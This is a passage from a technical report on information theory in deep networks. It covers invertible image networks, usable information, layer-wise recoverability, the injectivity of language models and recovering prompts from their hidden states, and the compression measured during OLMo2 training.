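Jacobsen and colleagues ran the 300-layer network backwards from its last block. The reconstructed validation images differed from the originals by about 3 parts in a million, which is close to the rounding error of the arithmetic.

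### What an invertible network proves

i-RevNet is a counterexample, on a large and difficult task, to the claim that good generalization requires a low I(X;T). The result is also stronger than Geiger's reading of ordinary convolutional layers as invertible on the data set, since i-RevNet can recover any image, including one that nobody has ever fed to it.

Ordinary networks may still benefit from losing information. The i-RevNet that matched the ResNet had seven times as many parameters, and the one of similar size had an error rate 2 percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues had tried few settings and expected further engineering to narrow the gap.

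Later designs narrowed the gap. *Reversible Vision Transformers* (2023) describes invertible vision transformers that match the originals in size and amount of computation, with little or no change in accuracy. *Reversible Column Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lists one such model and its original at 81.8% accuracy each. The paper's own largest model, which passes features between copies of a subnetwork through reversible connections, reached 90.0% with extra training data.

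Cai and colleagues also argue that preserving information improves accuracy. With similar compute, their reversible network scored 82.2%, against 78.8% for a version without reversible connections. However, the weaker version also combined its subnetworks differently, and an ordinary single network scored 81.9%, so information loss is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Their design also isn't fully lossless, since down-sampling inside each subnetwork can still discard detail.

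An invertible network can still compress geometrically, by shrinking the differences between inputs. Jacobsen and colleagues computed how strongly the last block of the 300-layer i-RevNet responds to small changes in an image. Of the 150,528 independent directions in which the image can change, 1,000 accounted for 80% of the squared response and 10,000 for 97%. Changes along most directions therefore barely affect the output. The exact inverse can recover these tiny differences, but a little noise or coarse rounding would erase many of them. i-RevNet shows that a network doesn't have to merge inputs exactly, though it may still need to draw them closer together. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that deep networks generalize because they gradually contract and separate the classes.

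### Information that a given decoder can use

To test this explanation, they trained two simple classifiers, one linear and one nearest-neighbour, on the activations at each depth, using 100 of the ImageNet classes. Both classifiers became more accurate with depth in both i-RevNet and the ResNet, although no layer can contain more information about the label than the one before it.

Part of the early rise in accuracy may come from the test, because the classifiers received only channel averages and the number of channels in i-RevNet grows from 12 to 3,072. But accuracy rose most sharply over the last three layers, where the number of channels stays the same.

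Mutual information cannot register such an improvement, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the observer to a chosen family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. They define usable information, or V-information, as

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any predictor in V can achieve, where p is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label given T. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors without access to T. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals I(T;Y).

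A small example uses the squaring block and four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. The outer two belong to one class and the inner two to the other. Each input is padded with a zero, as in the larger i-RevNet, and then goes through the block once.

| | Before the block | After the block |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of −3 | (0, −3) | (−3, 9) |
| Representation of −1 | (0, −1) | (−1, 1) |
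| Representation of 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Representation of 3 | (0, 3) | (3, 9) |
| I(X;T), bits | 2 | 2 |
| I(T;Y), bits | 1 | 1 |
| Usable by a linear classifier, bits | 0 | 1 |

Before the block, a linear classifier that raises the probability of the outer class at 3 must lower it at −3, so it can do no better than give each class a probability of one half. After the block, a threshold of 5 on the second number separates the classes. The block does the part of the computation that a linear classifier cannot do, without adding any information.

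Usable information can therefore rise from layer to layer, which the data processing inequality forbids for mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text from an encrypted message, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) similarly constructs a processing step that adds no information but improves the accuracy of classifiers that learn from limited data.

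Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that depends on the number of samples and on how flexible the predictors in V are. For linear predictors with bounded weights and data, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, and the bound does not depend directly on the layer's width. Shannon information has no such guarantee in wide layers. However, the estimate of usable information depends on both the layer and the decoder, so a low value may mean only that the decoder was too weak.

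### Rebuilding whole images

The same idea applies when the decoder's target is the image instead of the label. *Super-Resolution in the Right Latent Space* (Lei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested both targets on DINOv3-L, a 24-layer image network trained without labels. From the first layer to the last, the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet rose from 6.5% to 83.6%, while the typical pixel error of a small image decoder grew from about 0.9% to 3.9% of the brightness range (converted from the reported 40.95 and 28.09 decibels). Lei and colleagues fitted each decoder to only a few images, though, and a decoder can partly memorize a set that small, so the errors on new images could be much larger.

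How good a reconstruction looks also depends on the decoder and the measure used. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, trained a large decoder on the features of DINOv2-B, an earlier network of the same family. On a measure that compares the overall statistics of reconstructed and original images, it scored 0.49 (lower is better), while SD-VAE, an encoder and decoder trained specifically for reconstruction, scored 0.62. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) compares each image with its own reconstruction, and on that measure DINOv2-B did considerably worse than SD-VAE, at 0.255 against 0.14. The first measure does not penalize a decoder for adding realistic detail that was not in the original image.

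A poor reconstruction doesn't prove that the features have lost information. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026), in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, rebuilt photographs of two similar blue bird species from the features of a ResNet-50. The chestnut wing patch that distinguishes the species became harder to see in images rebuilt from later blocks. At block 16, classifiers told the species apart with 82.5% accuracy from the rebuilt images but 93.3% from the features. The test used only 60 photographs, but the gap suggests that the features still contained much of the cue and that the reconstruction had lost it.

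Some layers also preserve enough information to recover a recognizable image after heavy noise is added to their activations. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to a layer's activations and then searched for an image that would produce the noisy values. In the lower layers of VGG19, a close relative of VGG16, the rebuilt image still correlated above 0.9 with the original when the noisy activations correlated only 0.3 with the clean ones. Different images must therefore produce activations in these layers that differ by much more than a late decimal place. Deeper layers tolerated less noise, and images made of random pixels tolerated none, so the method relies on the regular structure of natural images.

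### One layer and one patch at a time

A decoder for whole images has to undo every layer up to the one under study, so a bad result doesn't reveal where the detail went. Spiridonov and colleagues instead tested each convolutional layer against its own input, in nine networks trained on ImageNet. Take a layer with 128 filters, each covering 3 by 3 positions in 128 channels. At every position it reads a patch of 1,152 numbers and produces 128. Spiridonov and colleagues took one such patch from each of 40,000 images, computed the layer's response, and fitted the best linear decoder from the response back to the patch. They solved for this decoder directly, so its quality did not depend on a training run. On patches from another 8,000 images, they then measured recoverability:

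R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches).

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than always guessing the average patch.

In seven of the nine networks, R² fell from near 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.4, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. It ended higher in the other two, at 0.66 in MobileNetV2 and 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0.

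Depth alone does not explain the fall. Layers in ResNet-50 that only expand the number of channels had values near 1.0 at every depth. A better predictor was effective compression, which is the number of directions that hold 98% of the variance in the input patches, divided by the number of outputs. Below 1, the layer has enough outputs to carry nearly all the variation. Four ResNet-50 layers, all with 1,152 inputs and 128 outputs per patch, illustrate the effect:

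| Layer, in order of depth | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

To see what training contributes, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones and left the other layers as trained. They tested 13 models, four of them trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 data sets. Recoverability was lower with trained weights than with random ones in 10 of the 13, but the average differences were small, from −0.10 to +0.04. Most of the loss therefore comes from the shape of the layer and the variety of its inputs, not from filters that have learned to discard detail. Small differences can hide opposing effects, because copying only the directions of the trained filters (their singular vectors) into a random layer usually raised recoverability, whereas copying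 how often each unit is active lowered it in every model.

Training can still affect recoverability through the inputs, because the random layers received patches from a trained network. In the last layer of ResNet-18, R² was 0.93 after training on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 but 0.49 after training on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Random weights showed nearly the same average difference between the two data sets, which suggests that the inputs cause it. One plausible reason is that a network with fewer classes to separate produces simpler activations in its deep layers, which are easier to reconstruct. If so, high recoverability late in a network can be a sign that earlier layers have already compressed the image.

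For the same reason, an R² of 0.3 in the last layer doesn't mean that 30% of the image remains. The layer may not even have lost 70% of its own input. Neighbouring patches overlap, so a 3-by-3 layer uses most input values at nine positions, while the decoder receives the response at only one. If the layer has as many output channels as input channels and does not down-sample, its full output contains as many numbers as its full input, and a decoder given the full output might recover much more. Wider, nonlinear decoders also recovered more from the layers that compress, so the reported values are lower bounds.

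Nor does R² count bits. Suppose that a patch has ten independent Gaussian components, one with variance 91 and nine with variance 1, and that a layer passes on some of them with noise of variance 0.01. (The example is original to this account.)

| What the layer passes on | R² | Information about the patch, bits |
|---|---|---|
| The large component | 0.91 | 6.6 |
| The nine small components | 0.09 | 30.0 |

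The large component accounts for most of the variance, but the nine small ones together carry far more information. Spiridonov and colleagues found the same mismatch between variance and information when they modelled the patches of four ResNet-18 layers as Gaussian, which let them compute the information exactly. In 6 of 16 comparisons between trained and random filters, the filters with the higher R² carried fewer bits.

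## Language models that keep their input exactly yet appear to compress it

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design, every layer produces one vector per token, called its hidden state. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the state at the last position can depend on the whole prompt.

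Two recent papers seem to disagree about what happens to the prompt inside a language model, but they can both be right because they measured different things. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states, before and after training. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reported that the open model OLMo2 7B first gained information about its input, then lost information for most of its training.

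### Why two prompts almost never collide

Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length. Every component must be an analytic function of the weights. Tanh, GELU and layer normalization with the usual small constant that prevents division by zero meet this condition, but ReLU does not. The starting weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Training must take a finite number of gradient descent steps, on the full data or on batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

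The proof compares two prompts, s and s′. Write θ for all the weights and r for the last layer's state at the last position, and let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If they end in different tokens, switching off everything except the token embeddings makes the last state depend only on the last token. If they differ earlier, an attention head can be set to copy the first differing token to the last position. Random starting weights therefore separate the pair with probability 1, and because there are finitely many prompts below the length limit, the same weights separate all of them.

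The corresponding argument for ordinary tanh networks did not rule out training ending at one of the exceptional weight settings. Nikolaou and colleagues rule this out for transformers. A gradient step moves θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. Outside a set of zero volume, this map is locally invertible, so it cannot flatten a region of positive volume into one of zero volume. If the starting weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, they therefore have zero probability of landing in the zero-volume collision set after finitely many steps.

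Collisions are still possible by design. If someone gives two tokens exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other changes nothing.

### An information plane with a single point

The theorem fixes the exact information values. The states at all positions of any layer determine the final state, which identifies the prompt, so every layer has

I(X;T) = H(X),

the entropy of the text. The curve is flat from the first training step to the last. For the last position alone, von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proved a version for each layer separately: either no choice of weights keeps all prompts apart, or almost every choice does. The input embeddings are an example of the first case, because the last vector there knows nothing of the earlier tokens. A single attention layer removes that obstacle.

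The vertical axis, I(T;Y), is flat too. If Y is the text that follows the prompt, then I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), which depends on the language and not on the network. A model with random weights and a fully trained one therefore have the same coordinates in the exact information plane. On a sample of 100,000 distinct prompts, I(X;T) is 16.6 bits for both, the maximum possible.

### The search for collisions

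Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six language models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, code and a mixed collection, and compared the last-position states of all 5 billion pairs. They found no collision in any layer, counting any distance below 0.000001 as one. The smallest distances in four of the models were:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
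|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances between states grow with depth, but so do the lengths of the states. Von Strauss found that the ratio of distance to average state length stays roughly constant from layer to layer. The ratio also stayed within a narrow range while a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch.

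In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, compared the results, and again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, which fits Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the same procedure would give only about 13 billion pairs. Both numbers are tiny compared with the number of possible prompts, so the size of the gaps between states is better evidence than the absence of exact matches.

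### Recovering the text

Injectivity guarantees that the prompt is recoverable in principle. Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers it in practice from the states at every position of one layer. It needs the model's weights and works from left to right:

1. Choose a candidate for the first token and run it through the model.
2. Compare the resulting state with the observed one. If they differ, try another candidate, using gradients to pick a likely one.
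3. When the states match, keep the token and move to the next position.

The search takes at most one trial per vocabulary entry at each position. It also tolerates noise if the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates' states. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

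In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tested a slower variant that optimises a continuous vector for each position and picks a real token only at the end. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more optimisation steps and more candidates to check. Most failures involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together. SipIt recovered every prompt in a direct comparison on 100 of them, so the failures came from the search and not from collisions.

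Recovering the text is much harder from only one vector. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to rebuild a text from the last layer's state at the last position. For a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, the decoders recovered 35% of tokens from 16-token texts but only 5% from 512-token texts. In smaller transformers, training on next-token prediction only raised accuracy from 4.7% to 5.0%. When Badger trained the same kind of network to reproduce its input, a new decoder recovered 34%, so the method can find information that is stored in an accessible form.

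Badger concludes that these embeddings contain little information about the input. This is true of the information a decoder can learn to extract with a fixed amount of compute, which is close to usable information, but it is not true of Shannon information. Badger also points out that distinct inputs in any practical data set almost certainly have distinct embeddings.

Prompts are easier to recover with access to more of the model's internal values. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), the attention values that a server caches for a single layer are enough to recover a prompt. The model's written answer reveals less about the prompt, since many prompts can lead to the same answer. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) therefore look for prompts that would produce a similar response, whether or not they match the original.

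### What low precision changes

The proofs treat weights and activations as real numbers, but language models often run in bf16, a 16-bit format. Von Strauss notes that the proof that training preserves injectivity also doesn't cover low-precision updates or gradient clipping.

A count made for this report shows that the theorem cannot hold for every prompt in 16-bit arithmetic. The last state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes up to 17 bits to specify, so beyond about 3,860 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states. The model accepts prompts of about 128,000 tokens, so some of them must share a last state. The count does not show that two sensible prompts ever do, because almost all possible prompts are random strings of tokens and ordinary text has far less entropy. It also does not apply to the states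 at all positions together, because their number grows with the prompt.

Repetitive text carries a more realistic risk. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that repeating a sequence's last token changes the final state by an arbitrarily small amount as the sequence grows, if the effect of position fades with distance. The two states can still differ in exact arithmetic, but rounding can remove the difference. Suppose an attention head averages evenly over one 0 and a run of 1s. The average is 0.9677 with 30 ones and 0.9688 with 31. bf16 values just below 1 are 1/256 apart, so both averages round to 0.96875. A real model has many other heads, whose outputs may still differ between the two sequences.

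Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of 1s ending in 0. At around 300 digits, it began to answer 1. This fits their theory, but a wrong answer alone does not prove a collision, because the model may represent two inputs differently and still give the same answer.

Von Strauss tested the effect of numerical precision on prompts drawn from 100,000 texts. Models from the Llama and Qwen families showed no collisions when run in bf16, or when their finished states were rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in deeper layers. If all 100,000 texts were in the comparison, the collision formula limits the resulting loss to about 0.03 bits out of 16.6, so the information curve would look flat even where coarse rounding breaks injectivity.

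The rounding was also coarser than it needed to be. Von Strauss set the spacing for a whole layer from its largest activation, so one outlier could make the spacing too wide for all the other values. If m is the smallest distance between two states and d is the number of units, a spacing below m/√d cannot make two states collide. Von Strauss estimated m from the first percentile of nearest-neighbour distances, which can exceed the true minimum, so the check against this condition is only approximate.

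Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights instead, to 8 and 4 bits, and found no collisions. They write that the rounding more than doubled the smallest distance between final states. Their table supports this for all three models at 8 bits, but only for Phi-4-mini at 4 bits. The theorem no longer covers the rounded weights, because they lie on a grid with no volume, but the activations keep enough precision to separate the prompts.

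### How soft entropy measures a language model

Hidden states can be distinct and still very close. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, *TIDE* (2026) found that swapping certain tokens, such as one number for another, barely moved the hidden states through most of the layers. An exact count doesn't depend on how close the states are, but the measure used by Conklin and colleagues does.

Conklin had introduced this measure, soft entropy, in *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). For each layer, it works as follows:

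1. Scale every hidden state to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Draw 100 random reference points on the unit sphere.
3. Compute the cosine between the state and each reference point, divide by a temperature ε, and apply softmax. This gives the state 100 weights that add up to 1, with the largest on the nearest points.
4. Average the weights over all states in the sample and compute the Shannon entropy of the result.
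5. Do the same for the states that share a label, such as the same current token. Subtract the average of these entropies from the total.

Soft entropy gives the ordinary mutual information between the label and a noisier version of the state, a single reference point drawn at random according to the state's weights. It therefore cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Conklin and colleagues divide by this maximum and average over all layers, so each training checkpoint has one value for the whole model, and opposite changes in different layers can cancel out.

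The values are low. The highest value for the current token among finished open models was 0.15, or about 1 bit, yet SipIt can identify that token exactly from the states of a single layer.

### The effect of temperature

The temperature sets how close two directions must be to count as similar. A small example worked out here shows how much this matters. A layer has two units and two reference points on opposite sides of a circle. Its four inputs are equally likely, and each has its own label. Early in training, the cosines between the inputs' states and the first reference point are −0.12, −0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. Later they are −0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54.

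| Measure | Early, bits | Later, bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft entropy, ε = 1 | 0.01 | 0.13 | Rises |
| Soft entropy, ε = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.81 | Rises |
| Soft entropy, ε = 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.81 | Falls |
| Exact I(X;T) | 2.00 | 2.00 | None |

At high temperatures, the weights change gradually with the cosine, so the information rises as the states spread out. At the lowest temperature, only the nearer reference point matters, and the early states split evenly between the two points while three of the later states share one. The same change in the layer therefore looks like expansion or compression depending on ε.

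Conklin and colleagues did not choose their temperature by looking at the curves. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, and a fixed temperature would make all the weights almost equal. They therefore calibrate it to the number of dimensions d and reference points m, approximately as

ε ≈ 1/√(2d ln m).

The temperature is about 0.005 for 4,096 dimensions and 100 points, while the cosines of random directions typically vary by about 0.016. The temperature stays the same throughout a model's training, so any movement in the curve comes from a change in the states.

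Whether other reasonable temperatures would show the same two phases remains untested. Conklin and colleagues checked three data sets and halved the number of reference points, and the phases still appeared. But recalibrating for 50 points raises the temperature by only about 8%, so halving the reference points tests little of the range in which the toy example changes direction.

### Tokens in place of the full context

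Conklin and colleagues also had to choose labels. Most long contexts occur only once, so they used the current token alone or with the one, two or three tokens before it. For Y they used the same number of following tokens. They measured 10,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long.

With single-token labels, the horizontal axis shows how well a coarse version of the state identifies the current token. Information about the earlier context counts as noise. A model that uses more of its state to represent context can therefore score lower on this axis without losing any information about its input. In the OLMo2 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had more token information and less context information than the larger models.

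Short labels also affect the bound that Conklin and colleagues use to define optimal compression. They draw it as the line I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z), where Z is their symbol for the representation, and measure optimality as the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z). They acknowledge that the true information-bottleneck limit can lie below this line, so a model could be optimal with a ratio under 1. They chose the line because computing the true limit failed for vocabularies above about 50,000 tokens.

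Another problem is that the line follows from the data processing inequality, which requires the representation to depend only on X, whereas a hidden state also depends on tokens outside a short label. Suppose the text is always "A x A" or "B x B", and the state at x records only the first letter. The state then has no information about the current token but 1 bit about the next, so it lies above the supposed bound.

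Long labels have a different weakness because many are rare. If a four-token sequence and its continuation each occur only once, both labels apply only to the same single state. The two conditional entropies are then equal, and so are I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z), whatever the network computes. Rare labels thus push the ratio towards 1, which may partly explain the finding that models compress longer contexts more optimally. Conklin and colleagues consider their estimates for up to three tokens reliable because they settle by about 5,000 samples, but describe the four-token estimates as noisy.

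### Expansion and compression in OLMo2

For OLMo2 7B with single-token labels, information about the following token rose first. In a second phase, which began as the training loss started to flatten, that information held steady while information about the current token fell slowly, and the model moved towards the line. With three- or four-token labels, both quantities fell in the second phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the text before and after a given point is too similar in kind for a model to compress one without the other.

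The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar path. The 1-billion version completed the expansion but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the line. Size alone does not explain the difference, because in Pythia, an older family trained on far less text, the 1.4-billion model compressed while the 6.9-billion one was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues think the larger Pythia model was undertrained, and that a model needs enough parameters for the amount and variety of its data to compress it.

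They also compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks. Models with less information about the current token tended to score higher (rank correlation −0.38). Information about the following token was almost uncorrelated with scores (0.08), but the ratio of the two had a correlation of 0.52. These models differ in size, data and training method, and those within a family are similar, so the correlation is weak evidence that compression improves performance.

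A separate quantity, preference information, has a stronger correlation of 0.76. It measures how well a model's hidden states separate preferred answers from rejected ones, using a data set with one of each for every prompt. It does not measure how much of the input the model has compressed. Preference information also predicted how well models follow precise instructions (0.39), which the compression ratio did not (0.07). The preferred answers are often also the more relevant or correct ones, which may be why the measure predicts scores in mathematics and reasoning as well.
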